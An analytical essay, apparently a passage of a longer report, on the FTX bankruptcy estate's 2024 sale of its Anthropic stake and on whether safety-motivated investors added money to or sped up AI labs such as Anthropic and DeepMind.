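After FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, its estate controlled Alameda's 44.5 million Anthropic shares. The estate's chief executive, John Ray, had done the same job at the failed energy company Enron. He had to turn a disorderly collection of cryptocurrency, property and start-up stakes into money for FTX's creditors, most of whom were customers. He sold the Anthropic shares in two batches in 2024, for about $30 a share.

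### A false start in 2023

By June 2023 the estate's investment bank, Perella Weinberg, was quietly offering the shares to investors, Semafor reported. Anthropic had raised $750 million in the previous few months, and investors valued it at $4.6 billion. Alameda's stake was then somewhere between its original 13.56% and the 7.84% it had shrunk to by January 2024. At that valuation, it was worth between these two amounts:

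7.84% × $4.6 billion = about $360 million

13.56% × $4.6 billion = about $620 million

A sale might therefore not have recovered even the $500 million that Alameda had paid.

The bankers discussed whether to sell everything or keep some shares in case AI companies continued to rise in value. They had reason to hesitate because in March 2023 the estate had sold for $96 million the right to buy 800 million units of an obscure cryptocurrency. The coin began trading two months later, and by June that right would have been worth $730 million. Semafor warned that an early sale of the Anthropic shares might also become a famous missed opportunity, but added that bankruptcy managers are not particularly good at betting on a start-up's growth.

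The attempt to sell failed after months of due diligence, the checks buyers make before they commit, according to CoinDesk's *FTX to Sell $884M of Anthropic Shares to Two Dozen Institutional Investors* (2024). In autumn 2023, Amazon promised Anthropic up to $4 billion and Google up to $2 billion, ABI noted. The failed sale was lucky for creditors, because the estate later sold its shares for two to four times what the June 2023 valuation implied.

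### Permission to sell

A bankrupt company needs a court's permission to sell an important asset, and it normally has to file a separate motion for each sale. On 2 February 2024 the estate asked for more flexibility. Cryptonewz's *FTX Seeks to Sell 8% Stake in Anthropic for Sake of 'Shareholders'* (2024) reported that the estate wanted the court to approve a set of procedures in advance, so that it could choose the best time to sell. It could then sell the shares in several batches, giving creditors a short period to object to each sale.

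The estate argued that shares in young AI companies were volatile and that demand might fade while it waited for a ruling on each sale. The Block's *Judge approves FTX plan to sell $1B stake in AI startup Anthropic* reports that the estate also asked for a fast decision. Judge John Dorsey of the Delaware bankruptcy court heard the motion on 22 February.

PYMNTS's *Judge Approves FTX Proposal to Sell Stake in Anthropic* reported that some customers objected to the sale. Citing evidence from Sam Bankman-Fried's criminal trial, they said FTX had bought the shares with embezzled money. American courts sometimes let theft victims claim whatever the thief bought with their money. If Dorsey had accepted such a claim, the customers could have taken the shares and any rise in their value, leaving none of it for FTX's other creditors.

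Andrew Dietderich, a lawyer for the estate, replied that it was selling everything and "putting the money in the bank". He saw no difference between the customers' rights to the Anthropic money and their rights to the proceeds of any other asset, since all of it went into the same mixed accounts. Mixing the money would make it harder to tell later which dollars came from Anthropic, but the sale records would still allow a court to award an equal sum.

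The two sides settled by adding language about creditors' rights to the order, which let the sale go ahead and the objectors make their claim later, according to CryptoSlate's *FTX secures court approval to sell 8% Anthropic stake*. The compromise protected the customers' possible claim to the sale price, which came to $1.34 billion, but gave up the shares, so the buyers would keep any later gain even if the customers won. Creditors were still disputing who should benefit when the estate announced its final sale at the end of May, BeInCrypto's *Bankrupt FTX to Earn $800 Million from Anthropic Stake Sale* reported.

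### Anthropic's say over the buyers

The estate had told the court it would work with Anthropic on the sale. According to CNBC's *Anthropic privately rules out Saudi Arabia as potential investor* (2024), Dario and Daniela Amodei had the right to challenge any buyer but took no part in the talks with investors. Private companies commonly restrict who may buy their shares, and Anthropic could use this right even though it received none of the money from the sale.

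CNBC also reported that Anthropic's executives had told the bankers they would not accept Saudi money. One of its sources said the executives cited national security. The report is plausible but rests on anonymous sources, and Anthropic declined to comment. The Block's *OpenAI rival Anthropic selling FTX stake* and The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors* repeat the story but credit CNBC, so they do not confirm it independently. None of the buyers that the press named from the court filings was Saudi, which fits the report but could have happened without a ban.

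CNBC's sources said that the founders did not plan to challenge Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund owned by another Gulf government, Abu Dhabi's. Mubadala became the largest buyer. CNBC suggested that the concern about Saudi Arabia might involve technology with military uses and the kingdom's warmer relations with China. A public explanation from Anthropic would make it easier to understand why the founders accepted one Gulf state and not the other.

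### Two sales at $30 a share

On 22 March 2024 the estate filed notice of a sale worth $884 million to about two dozen buyers. Creditors had until 1 April to object, according to Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*, and the sale closed that month. ATIC, a technology investment company owned by Mubadala, bought 16,664,167 shares for $500 million. This was more than half of the shares sold and just under 3% of Anthropic at the time.

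Jane Street, the trading firm where Bankman-Fried and Caroline Ellison worked before FTX, spent nearly $100 million on the shares. Its head of quantitative research, Craig Falls, invested $20 million of his own money, Unchained reported. The other buyers included the Ford Foundation, the venture firm HOF Capital and funds run by the asset manager Fidelity.

The estate announced the sale of the rest on 31 May, for $452 million, and completed it in June. The venture capital firm G Squared was the largest buyer in this batch, with 4.5 million shares, according to crypto.news' *FTX sells remaining Anthropic shares for $452m*. More than 20 others took the remainder. The table combines the reported figures, with some share counts worked out from the price of $30:

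| Buyer | Sale completed | Shares | Price paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATIC (Mubadala) | April 2024 | 16.7 million | $500 million |
| Jane Street | April 2024 | about 3.3 million | nearly $100 million |
| Fidelity funds | April 2024 | about 1.5 million | $44 million |
| Craig Falls | April 2024 | about 0.7 million | $20 million |
| Others, including the Ford Foundation and HOF Capital | April 2024 | about 7.3 million | about $220 million |
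| G Squared | June 2024 | 4.5 million | $135 million |
| Others | June 2024 | about 10.6 million | about $317 million |
| Total | | 44.5 million | about $1.34 billion |

The estate sold the shares for about $836 million more than Alameda had paid, before costs. BeInCrypto's figure of about $800 million for total proceeds is too low, since the first sale alone brought in more than that.

The price was close to the market price. CNBC's sources said the estate was offering the shares at Anthropic's latest valuation, $18.4 billion. Anthropic had about 568 million shares in January 2024, which would put that valuation at about $32 a share. The estate may have given buyers a discount of about 7%, or Anthropic may have issued more shares by March. But Blockworks' *FTX can sell its Anthropic stake, judge rules* cited a New York Times report that valued the company at $15 billion, or about $26 a share,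 which would mean the estate got a good price.

### Who received the money

The estate added the proceeds to the general pool for creditors. In October 2024 the court approved a plan to pay them a total of between $14.7 billion and $16.5 billion, according to Minfin's *FTX продала акции Anthropic за $1,34 млрд*. The Anthropic shares supplied 8% to 9% of that total.

The FTX Recovery Trust, a new body, took over the remaining assets and makes the payments. iProUP reported that the trust had distributed about $10 billion before it began paying out another $900 million or so on 31 July 2026. By then the main customer groups had received 105% of their approved claims, and holders of "convenience claims", mostly small ones that the plan handles separately, 120%.

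These percentages are of each account's dollar value on 11 November 2022, when FTX filed for bankruptcy. Many customers had held bitcoin or other coins whose prices later rose several times over, so they got back much less than the coins would have been worth. Dorsey ruled that American law requires a court to value debts as of the filing date.

The rule makes more sense when there is too little money for everyone. Suppose one customer had $20,000 in cash on the exchange and another had coins worth $20,000, and the estate has $40,000 to share between them. At filing-date values, each gets $20,000. If the coins have since quadrupled and the court uses the new price, the second customer has a claim for $80,000 and takes four fifths of the pool:

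coin holder: $40,000 × 80 ÷ 100 = $32,000

cash holder: $40,000 × 20 ÷ 100 = $8,000

The cash holder would then be paying for a gain that the estate never made, because FTX did not have all the coins shown in its customers' accounts. The journalist Liz Hoffman (2024) pointed out in *As SBF is sentenced, his successor defends cleanup of messy aftermath* that Bankman-Fried had secretly sold many of them before the collapse. The rule is harder to accept when an estate can pay every dollar claim and still has money left, which is why many customers remain angry after receiving more than 100% of their claims.

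### What the shares would have been worth

Anthropic split its shares 10 for 1 in September 2026, so each old share became ten new ones. Two months later, on 19 November, the new shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading:

44.54 million × 10 = 445.4 million shares

445.4 million × $97.17 = about $43.3 billion

That is about 32 times what the estate received. Estimates from just before the listing were lower because they used expected prices. The New York Times' *How Sam Bankman-Fried Lost Out on a $35 Billion Jackpot From Anthropic* (2026) gives one such estimate in its headline.

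Some much larger figures are wrong. In October 2026 The Economist's *Sam Bankman-Fried says he has paid his debts* suggested that the stake might be worth $160 billion. That is 8% of a $2 trillion company, but dilution since 2024 had reduced the holding to about 2.5%. iProUP repeats an estimate of $117.6 billion, which is exactly 7.84% of $1.5 trillion, so it probably ignores dilution too.

The estate could not have collected even the $43.3 billion that day. Existing shareholders usually have to accept a lock-up, a period after a listing when they may not sell, and Anthropic's price soon fell. If the company's value dropped from $1.76 trillion to $1 trillion, the estate's shares would be worth about $25 billion. They would also have been hard to sell all at once, because the holding was more than half the size of Anthropic's planned public offering of 825 million shares. Buyers would probably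 have demanded a discount.

Waiting would also have delayed payments to creditors by more than two years. If they could have earned 9% a year on the $1.34 billion, the delay would have cost them about $310 million by the time of the listing. That and the other costs are small compared with the gain. If the estate had sold for half of $25 billion, it would still have received about nine times as much as it did in 2024. But its managers would not have known that a listing was coming. As late as June 2026, when Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus, it said only that this gave it the option to go public.

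### Whether the managers sold too early

Some customers wanted the estate to keep the shares at the time. One of them, Sunil Kavuri, who later testified at Bankman-Fried's sentencing, says he foresaw that the stake would become one of the estate's most valuable assets. HeadTopics reports that Ray came across as misinformed about the stake's potential.

Other critics say the estate habitually sold assets too quickly. In 2024 it sold nearly $2 billion of SOL, the cryptocurrency of the Solana network, at a steep discount. Louis d'Origny, an FTX customer who had founded a business that bought other customers' claims, told Fortune that the estate should have sold it gradually (*FTX just sold nearly $2 billion of SOL at a steep discount*, 2024). The estate also got only $50 million for LedgerX, a trading business that had cost FTX's American arm $298 million. By contrast, it sold its Anthropic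 shares near the market price to dozens of competing investors.

In March 2026, Bankman-Fried wrote on X that the lawyer who put FTX into bankruptcy had called Anthropic worthless and then sold the stake, according to Dagens PS's *Bedragaren satsade kundernas pengar på Anthropic. Förlorade 372 miljarder*, which relays the Financial Times. Someone may have called the company worthless in the first weeks of the bankruptcy, when the estate had few reliable records. But the estate cannot have held that view for long, since its bankers were already offering the shares for hundreds of millions of dollars in June 2023.

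Ray replied to Bankman-Fried's complaints by saying that Bankman-Fried had gambled with customers' money. That answers Bankman-Fried but not Kavuri, who was a victim. Ray gave a better defence in his interview with Hoffman, where he said that he would keep working as long as the money he spent could produce recoveries for victims, and that the estate could not simply dump its holdings on the market. Hoffman added that the creditors got to approve any sale, and she thought Ray's decision not to pursue the value of Bankman-Fried's investments was defensible.

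The managers also had good reason to be more cautious than an ordinary investor, because creditors would have borne most of the losses from waiting but might have received little of the gain. Suppose an estate owes customers $100 and has $90 in cash and shares worth $15. If it sells the shares, it can pay everyone in full. If it keeps them and they become worthless, the customers lose $10. If the shares triple, the customers are still owed only $100 plus interest, and the rest may go to someone else.

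Regulators with claims of about $9 billion against FTX had agreed to wait until customers were repaid, so they might have received much of any surplus. A bankrupt company's owners are paid only after all its creditors, and Bankman-Fried owned 90% of Alameda. The government could have used his $11 billion forfeiture order to claim whatever reached him. Kavuri and the other objectors might have had a right to the gain if a court had agreed that the shares belonged to customers, but the managers could not assume that it would.

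In March 2024, selling most of the shares was a sound decision. The estate had $6.4 billion in cash and expected to repay customers in full, but partly because of the Anthropic sale, and it was still disputing an $8 billion tax claim. Anthropic faced much larger competitors, and its valuation had quadrupled in nine months, so a sharp fall was easy to imagine. Sophisticated investors such as Jane Street were willing to pay $30 a share but apparently not much more, and Ray had no obvious reason to think the shares were worth more than that.

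The June sale is easier to criticise. By then the estate had already collected $884 million from Anthropic, and the remaining shares brought in $452 million, or about 3% of what the October plan would distribute. If the estate had kept only those shares, they would have been worth about $14.6 billion at the first-day close:

15.07 million × 10 × $97.17 = about $14.6 billion

The bankruptcy's fees were approaching $1 billion by early 2025, but the whole case would not have had to stay open just to hold a block of shares. The FTX Recovery Trust could have kept the shares, since it was still making payments when Anthropic prepared to list.

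A fairer solution might have let customers choose between cash and a share in a fund that held the remaining stock, so that those who wanted the risk could have kept the gain. Creditors of Celsius, another failed cryptocurrency company, similarly became owners of a bitcoin-mining business. Anthropic would probably have had to approve such a fund, and the estate would have had to persuade the regulators to let customers have the profit. Minutes of the estate's talks with creditors would show whether anyone proposed this. The critics have a good case against the June sale if Ray rejected the idea without seeking Anthropic's consent, but creditors' representatives share the responsibility if they preferred cash.

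### What changed at Anthropic

Anthropic's ownership changed more than its control did. Bankman-Fried had no vote or board seat, and the buyers got the same non-voting shares.

Jaan Tallinn's displacement argument implies that the sale was a step backwards. A sovereign wealth fund, a trading firm and dozens of other investors took over a stake whose original buyer claimed to fear uncontrolled AI. Some of them may share that fear, but the reports of the sale don't suggest that Anthropic or the estate chose them for that reason. The argument would be stronger if Anthropic had made a less cautious decision after the sale because a new owner asked for it. Their shares carried no votes, so the new owners would have had to persuade the founders, as Bankman-Fried would have.

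Bankman-Fried had lost any informal influence he had long before the sale. For 17 months, from the bankruptcy until April 2024, the shares belonged to managers whose job was to raise money for creditors. In that time Anthropic released Claude, created the special shares for its Long-Term Benefit Trust and raised billions from Amazon and Google. Mubadala may have more influence than the estate did because it can offer Anthropic more money in later rounds, but it could do that even if it had never bought Alameda's shares.

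## Would the labs have been funded anyway?

How much difference safety-motivated investors made depends on what the labs would have raised without them. An investor's additionality is the part of an outcome that would not have happened without that investor's money.

### Measuring an investor's effect

An investor can affect a lab by adding to its budget or by influencing its decisions:

effect = extra money × effect of each extra dollar + (this holder's influence − displaced holder's influence)

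The extra money is only what other investors would not have supplied. Anyone who thinks the lab makes the world more dangerous will count the effect of each extra dollar as negative. If nobody else would have bought the shares, the purchase displaced no other holder, so the last term is zero.

Suppose a lab wants $100 million. Other investors will supply half, and only one safety-minded backer is willing to supply the rest. The backer's investment then increases the lab's funding by the full $50 million.

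Now suppose the same lab is so popular that investors ask for $700 million of shares, including the backer's $50 million. Without the backer, there would still be $650 million of orders for $100 million of shares. If the price would have been the same, the backer has added no money. If slightly weaker demand would have lowered the price by 0.5%, the lab would have raised $99.5 million from the same shares, so the backer has added $0.5 million, or 1% of the investment.

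To compare the two cases, suppose that someone who trusts the lab counts each extra $1 million as one point of benefit, and a critic counts it as one point of harm. Suppose also that the backer's influence is worth 20 points when the lab badly needs the money and 3 when it does not, and that a displaced investor's influence would have been worth 1.

| | No other taker | Oversubscribed sevenfold |
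|---|---|---|
| Extra money | $50 million | $0.5 million |
| Gain in influence | 20 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| Total for someone who trusts the lab | 50 + 20 = 70 | 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 |
| Total for a critic | −50 + 20 = −30 | −0.5 + 2 = 1.5 |

In the oversubscribed round, even the critic can approve of the investment because it adds almost no money, but it also achieves very little. In the round with no other investor, the critic would approve only if the backer's influence were worth more than 50 points.

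Investors seldom know whether someone else would have funded a lab in their place. If an investor puts in $50 million and there is a 60% chance that someone else would have provided the same amount, the expected extra funding is 40% of $50 million, or $20 million. A replacement might also have come later. If the lab would otherwise have waited nine months for the money, the investment lets it start the work nine months sooner, which could matter a great deal in a fast-moving field.

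Several backers can also be essential at once. If a lab needs at least $100 million to start and three people offer $40 million each, the lab can't start if any one of them withdraws. Each can truthfully say that the lab would not exist without them, but giving each of them full credit would count the same lab three times.

### Leverage and responsibility

An investor's bargaining power also depends on the extra money, because that is what the lab loses if the investor withdraws. In the first case, the backer can threaten the lab with the loss of $50 million and might get a board seat or a binding limit on what the lab builds. In the second case, the lab would lose at most $0.5 million, so the founders can refuse such demands.

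Someone who invests for safety can't claim both to have great leverage over a lab and that the lab would have been funded anyway. The more a round depends on an investor, the more reason the founders have to give something in return, but the more responsible the investor is for what the lab becomes.

A lab may want a particular investor for reasons other than money. Jaan Tallinn says Anthropic's founders preferred backers like him to investors who might push them towards profit. Such a backer may get concessions that the size of the investment would not justify. But if founders value the backer's name because it helps them recruit researchers, the name adds to the lab's resources as cash does, and the backer is responsible for that contribution too.

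A backer could also offer more than the market price in exchange for a safety commitment. In the oversubscribed case, paying 10% extra would give the lab about $5 million more for the same shares. A lab with $700 million of orders could probably raise that much by increasing its price slightly, so it would have little reason to accept a burdensome restriction.

A backer therefore uses leverage best by investing in a round where money is scarce and getting written terms that last after the lab has found richer investors. The backer still has to believe that those terms will do more good than the extra money does harm.

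### What impact investors have learned

People who invest partly to do social good have argued about this problem for years. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Paul Brest and Kelly Born proposed a strict test, under which an investment has an effect only if the company's social results are better than they would have been without it. To do that with money, the investor must provide more capital than the company would otherwise get, or charge less for it.

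Investors can pass this test fairly easily if they accept a lower return or a higher risk than the market would, because an ordinary investor would not offer the same terms. Brest and Born say the same of grants, though another donor can replace even a gift. When Elon Musk stopped giving to OpenAI, Reid Hoffman covered its salaries and running costs.

Investors who want the full market return have a harder time showing that their money makes a difference. Brest and Born think such investors add nothing by buying shares in large listed companies, but might add something in smaller private markets. There, other investors may lack information or wrongly assume that a company with a social purpose can't make money. An investor who sees what they have missed can do well financially and still supply money that nobody else would.

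That could describe Anthropic's first backers. Their enormous later returns do not show that others would have funded the company in 2021, since the shares may have been cheap because so few people wanted them.

An early investor can also attract others. Brest and Born describe how the Packard Foundation invested $1 million in EcoTrust, a sustainable forestry firm, and then lent it $10 million, partly to show mainstream investors that such forestry could be profitable. If a safety-minded lead investor draws others to an AI lab, the lab's funding increases by more than the lead puts in.

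The history Brest and Born give of microfinance, or small loans to poor people, resembles Anthropic's. Donors first gave grants to the Grameen Bank and other lenders, then investors offered cheap loans and capital, and eventually ordinary investors took over. In 2007 investors wanted far more shares in the Mexican lender Compartamos than were for sale. Brest and Born regard this as a success for the early backers, but warn that lenders may compromise their social mission as they become more profitable.

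A related body of research asks what happens when investors shun a company. Berk and van Binsbergen (2023), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, point out that a seller needs a buyer, so the immediate result is a change of owner. The company suffers only if the seller has to accept a lower price. It must then offer investors a higher return to raise new money, and some of its projects stop being worthwhile. They estimate the increase in that return, the company's cost of capital, as roughly:

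increase = market risk premium × shunned part of the market × f ÷ (1 − f) × (1 − correlation²)

The market risk premium is the extra annual return that investors demand for holding shares rather than safe assets, and f is the fraction of investors' wealth that avoids the shunned companies. The correlation measures how closely the shunned shares move with the rest of the market. If they move almost together, other investors can easily replace one with the other and need little persuading to do so. With the authors' figures for American shares:

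6% × 27% × (0.02 ÷ 0.98) × (1 − 0.93²) = about 0.004%

On $10 billion of capital, this comes to less than half a million dollars a year. Even if investors holding a third of the wealth avoided the companies, the increase would be only about 0.11 percentage points. Berk and van Binsbergen also found that companies' share prices rose by 0.24% when they joined an index of socially responsible shares, too little to distinguish from chance.

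Other researchers have found larger differences. Advisor Perspectives' *The Dubious Financial Impact of Impact Investing* (2022) cites a 2019 study in which companies with markedly worse social and environmental scores had expected returns 0.13 percentage points a month higher, or about 1.6 percentage points a year. That suggests these companies pay more for capital, as we would expect if investors boycotted them.

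*Climate Capitalists* (Gormsen, Huber and Oh, 2024) provides the best counter-evidence, using records of conference calls in which executives estimated their companies' cost of capital. Greener and more polluting companies gave similar estimates until 2016, when sustainable investing began to grow quickly. From then until 2023, the greener companies' estimates averaged about one percentage point lower. Among 53 energy and utility companies that gave separate figures for their divisions, estimates for renewable energy were also about one percentage point lower than those for fossil fuels.

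One percentage point is more than 200 times Berk and van Binsbergen's central estimate. The executives' figures matter because companies use them to decide what to build, but Gormsen and colleagues do not prove that sustainable investing caused the gap, since climate policy could have made green projects look safer over the same years. Nobody has precisely measured the difference in returns between polluting and green companies. When Gormsen and colleagues put 18 other recent papers on a comparable scale, the estimates ranged from −7 to 4 percentage points.

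Even the higher estimates are for trillions of dollars moving together, so they give one investor no reason to think that avoiding a listed AI company will slow it down. A private funding round is different because it has few buyers. When investors with 2% of the money leave a market, those who remain each have to hold about 2% more. But if the buyer of 86% of a round leaves, the others have to hold about seven times as much, and many will refuse unless the price is much lower.

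Some impact investors think the strict test is too narrow. In her reply to Brest and Born, Audrey Choi argued that change across a whole field matters more than whether one investment made a difference. Sterling Speirn thought that investors could have a substantial long-term effect even when a deal failed the test. On this wider view, early backers of AI labs deserve more credit but also bear more responsibility, since they may have helped persuade ordinary investors that labs were worth funding.

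David Wood objected that public markets are far from perfect, and pointed to investors who engage with companies after buying their shares. Berk and van Binsbergen also recommend engagement over selling, according to Advisor Perspectives. This advice is of limited use at Anthropic, because the founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can outvote everyone else.

### When money was scarce

The rounds that safety-minded people helped fund took place under very different conditions from Anthropic's recent ones. The last column gives a judgement, since nobody can observe what would have happened:

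| Round | Signs of scarcity | Signs of other willing buyers | Extra money per dollar from a safety-minded backer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's early rounds, from 2010 | Most investors thought AGI was absurd | Few at first; some commercial money later | Probably high at first, then lower |
| Anthropic Series A, 2021 | 21 of 22 venture firms reportedly declined | Eric Schmidt and a few others | Probably high |
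| Anthropic Series B, 2022 | Alameda bought about 86% | None known at the time; Google within a year | Probably high, at least for some months |
| Anthropic Series H, May 2026 | None | The round more than doubled its target | Almost none |
| Anthropic listing, November 2026 | None | About six times as many orders as shares | Almost none |

Money was scarcest for DeepMind's first round. Accounts of Demis Hassabis's search for a backer mention no offer similar in size to Peter Thiel's, so DeepMind probably couldn't have raised most of that money elsewhere. Some commercial money was available in the later rounds, but Founders Fund's refusal to lead the Series C suggests that few investors were eager to buy. A list of the offers Hassabis received for each round would show how much of Tallinn's 1% stake an investor indifferent to safety would have bought.

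The best account of how hard it was to fund Anthropic comes from Anjney Midha, an early investor who worked at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz in 2021. He and Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, approached 22 leading venture firms and 21 declined, according to *Anthropic估值4年暴增380倍！公司如何被21家創投拒絕到上看8000億美元？*, an article on the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網. Most said the idea was promising but unproven. Some asked what GPT-3 was, although it was OpenAI's best-known model and Brown was one of its main authors.

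The founders had hoped to raise $500 million but cut their target to $100 million. The article calls this a seed round, but the amount and date fit the $124 million Series A. The article credits early supporters from effective altruism with helping to rescue the company. Podcast Digest's *The Early Days of Anthropic & How 21 of 22 VCs Rejected It* gives more credit to people who understood machine learning, though several backers fit both descriptions.

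Midha told this story on the podcast 20VC (2026), when Anthropic was already very valuable, and it flatters an investor who said yes. But other reporting supports the general picture. Newcomer's *The Story of Anthropic’s Cap Table*, which draws on investor documents and half a dozen sources, says venture firms passed on Anthropic for years because they disliked its unusual structure and its focus on safety over sales. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO is a win for venture* adds that some balked at how much capital the company needed.

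This is hard to reconcile with Tallinn's view that the founders could have raised as much from venture capitalists, perhaps at a higher valuation. He may know of offers that were never made public. Without evidence of such offers, Midha's account is more convincing because it includes specific numbers and matches what other investors remember.

Anthropic would probably still have started without Tallinn, since its founders had already left OpenAI and a few other people were willing to invest. Share prices and his reported total suggest that he put in about $45 million. If nobody had replaced that money, the company would have raised about $79 million, 36% less than it did. It would have raised even less if other backers had been waiting for someone to lead. The displacement argument is therefore weak for the round in which Tallinn had the most leverage.

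Anthropic depended most on a single buyer in its Series B. Without the roughly $550 million that probably came from Alameda, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, it would have raised about $154 million over its first two rounds instead of $704 million, unless someone else had invested instead.

Nobody has publicly identified another investor who was ready to fund Anthropic in FTX's place in April 2022. Anthropic's share price had more than quadrupled since the first round, which could mean that several investors were competing or that Sam Bankman-Fried was willing to pay a lot. Anthropic sold him non-voting shares and kept him off the board. A company with no alternative would usually struggle to impose such terms on its largest buyer, so this is weak evidence that the founders had other options, but it is equally possible that Bankman-Fried didn't care about votes.

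There is better evidence that a replacement would have appeared later. In *OpenAI Rival Anthropic Raises Funding at $4.1 Billion Valuation*, Clark reported in 2023 that Google had invested $400 million. Forge Global's total for the Series B is $981.5 million, and subtracting the original announcement leaves almost exactly that amount:

$981.5 million − $580 million = $401.5 million

Google therefore seems to have paid the same price as Alameda about ten months later, after ChatGPT had made investors much more interested in AI. If Google would have bought Alameda's shares as well as its own, Bankman-Fried mainly gave Anthropic the money most of a year early. If Anthropic would have been too small by then to interest Google without Alameda's money, his effect was far larger. Anthropic's internal forecasts from early 2022 would show how long it could have continued on the money it had.

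Either way, of the backers who claimed a safety motive, Alameda may have supplied the most money that a lab would not otherwise have raised. Bankman-Fried had leverage because funding for the round was scarce, but he apparently didn't use it to obtain a safety commitment.

### When Anthropic had more offers than it needed

Investors changed their minds about Anthropic over the next three years. By June 2023, demand for shares in leading AI start-ups exceeded supply, Semafor reported. Menlo Ventures considered Anthropic too young for its fund for established companies and too expensive for its start-up fund, but invested anyway because it feared missing out. The investment firm Iconiq turned down the Series E, regretted it within two months and then put $3 billion into the Series F, according to Mint. The Straits Times reports in *Anthropic’s US$1.5 trillion debut rewrites venture capital’s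 playbook* that Sequoia Capital declined to invest at lower prices and first invested in early 2026, when the company was valued at $380 billion.

Anthropic could now choose its investors. One of Newcomer's sources said the company told venture firms that it wanted to keep each firm's stake below 2%, so that no single investor gained too much control. Replacing an indifferent investor with a careful one achieves little if the lab already limits what the indifferent one can do.

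Anthropic's Series H of May 2026 raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. The original target was $30 billion, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Surpasses OpenAI With $965 Bn Valuation After Latest Fundraise*. Techzine's *Anthropic raises $65B, nears trillion-dollar valuation* reports that cloud companies had already committed $15 billion of the total. The other $50 billion still exceeded the target.

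People who could not buy shares directly from Anthropic tried to buy them from existing holders, and *Anthropic's confidential S-1 signals summer AI IPO race could heat up fast* (Garfinkle, 2026) described the competition as "rabid". Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* reported that Anthropic named eight trading platforms and warned that any sale without its board's approval was void. Anthropic was trying to keep buyers out, so it did not need one more safety-minded investor to fill a round.

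Demand for the listing was just as strong. A week before it, investors had ordered about six times the shares on offer, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO is about six times oversubscribed, say sources* (2026). True demand was probably lower, because investors often ask for more shares than they want when they expect to receive only part of their order. But even demand for twice the shares on offer would have been more than enough to sell them all.

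Anthropic responded by increasing the offering by about 19% to 980 million shares and raising the price to $83 each, above its original range of $70 to $78, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). The banks then used their option to buy another 147 million shares, bringing the total raised to $93.5 billion, according to 金融界's *Anthropic行使超额配股权 集资金额将达935亿美元* (2026). Almost all the shares were new, so nearly all the money, before fees, went to Anthropic. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought a further $26 billion of shares privately at the same price.

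Anthropic had planned to raise at most $64.4 billion from the public offering, at the top of its original range, so strong demand across all the orders may have added as much as $29 billion. Six times $64.4 billion is about $386 billion, and an order for $100 million would have been less than 0.03% of that. The banks would almost certainly have chosen the same price and size without it. Since the listing, most purchases of Anthropic shares have been from other shareholders, so they add nothing to its budget.

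## Did safety-minded money speed up the race?

Investors who said they feared AI supplied most of Anthropic's first $704 million, when few others wanted to invest. They therefore share responsibility for whatever effect the company had on the pace of AI development. Critics say Anthropic added a competitor and made everyone hurry, while its leaders say it pushed the industry to be more careful.

Judging whether safety-minded money sped up the race means comparing the world with Anthropic to one in which its founders did something else. Anthropic's conduct alone cannot settle the question, because a careful lab can speed up a race just by joining it, and a lab that trains very powerful models may change little if its rivals would have trained them a month later.

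### What the founders would have done instead

Semafor reported that Dario Amodei had become a key figure in OpenAI's direction and had pushed forward the language models that led to ChatGPT. If he and Anthropic's other founders had stayed, OpenAI might have moved faster, but it would have faced one fewer competitor. This comparison is more relevant to the founders' effect on the race than to their investors', because Amodei was already leaving when Jaan Tallinn contacted him.

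Amodei's team could also have gone to Google, where he had worked before. Google had plenty of chips but was slow to release what it built. It announced a conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021 but did not open a chatbot to the public until after ChatGPT. The team would probably have released less there in its first two years, and would then have strengthened Google's response to OpenAI.

Without its early safety-minded backers, Anthropic would most likely have been smaller or come later. Without Tallinn, it might have raised about a third less in its first round, and without Alameda, it might have had to wait most of a year for Google's money. After ChatGPT, well-known researchers could raise huge sums without a product. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever helped start in June 2024, raised $1 billion within about three months. So the early backers probably brought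 Anthropic forward by a year or two, and it would have existed in some form without them. This estimate deserves only moderate confidence, because the founders might have gone to different employers while they waited.

### How much one lab can change

Suppose a lab will finish a new model in January, and its nearest rival will finish an equally good one in April. If the lab waits six weeks, the world gets a model of that quality six weeks later. If the lab waits a year, or never existed, the world gets the rival's model in April, three months later. In general:

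direct delay to the frontier = the lab's own delay or its lead over the nearest rival, whichever is smaller

The size of a lab's lead over its rivals therefore limits both the direct harm the lab can do by pushing ahead and the direct good it can do by waiting. A lab that trails them has no direct effect on the frontier either way.

StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart". If so, Anthropic can have directly advanced the frontier by only a few months at any one time. But the labs might be further apart without Anthropic, since each hurries when another gets ahead. Neither the effect of this indirect pressure nor the influence of a good example has an obvious limit.

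### The chatbot Anthropic held back

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, as the company explained a year later in "Core Views on AI Safety". OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Anthropic opened Claude to customers the following March, when it said the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

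If Anthropic had released Claude in mid-2022, it might have set off the rush into AI about half a year before ChatGPT did. Anthropic gave up a chance to be first, which is one of the more convincing examples of restraint in its history. The decision is good evidence that Anthropic was more careful than another lab might have been in its place, but it is no evidence that Anthropic's existence slowed the race, because without Anthropic there would have been no Claude to hold back.

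Anthropic may even have hurried OpenAI without releasing anything. The journalist Karen Hao has reported that OpenAI's leaders released ChatGPT when they did partly because they had heard Anthropic was working on a chatbot. If she is right, Anthropic was speeding up the race within two years of its founding. The effect was probably a matter of months, since OpenAI was already preparing GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. This inference deserves low to moderate confidence because Hao's account relies on people inside OpenAI. OpenAI executives' messages to each other from November 2022 would confirm or refute it.

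### The scaling policy and its imitators

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorts models into levels by the harm they could do and sets safeguards for each level. According to the newsletter Memorandum, the policy included a hard pledge never to train more capable models unless adequate safety measures were in place.

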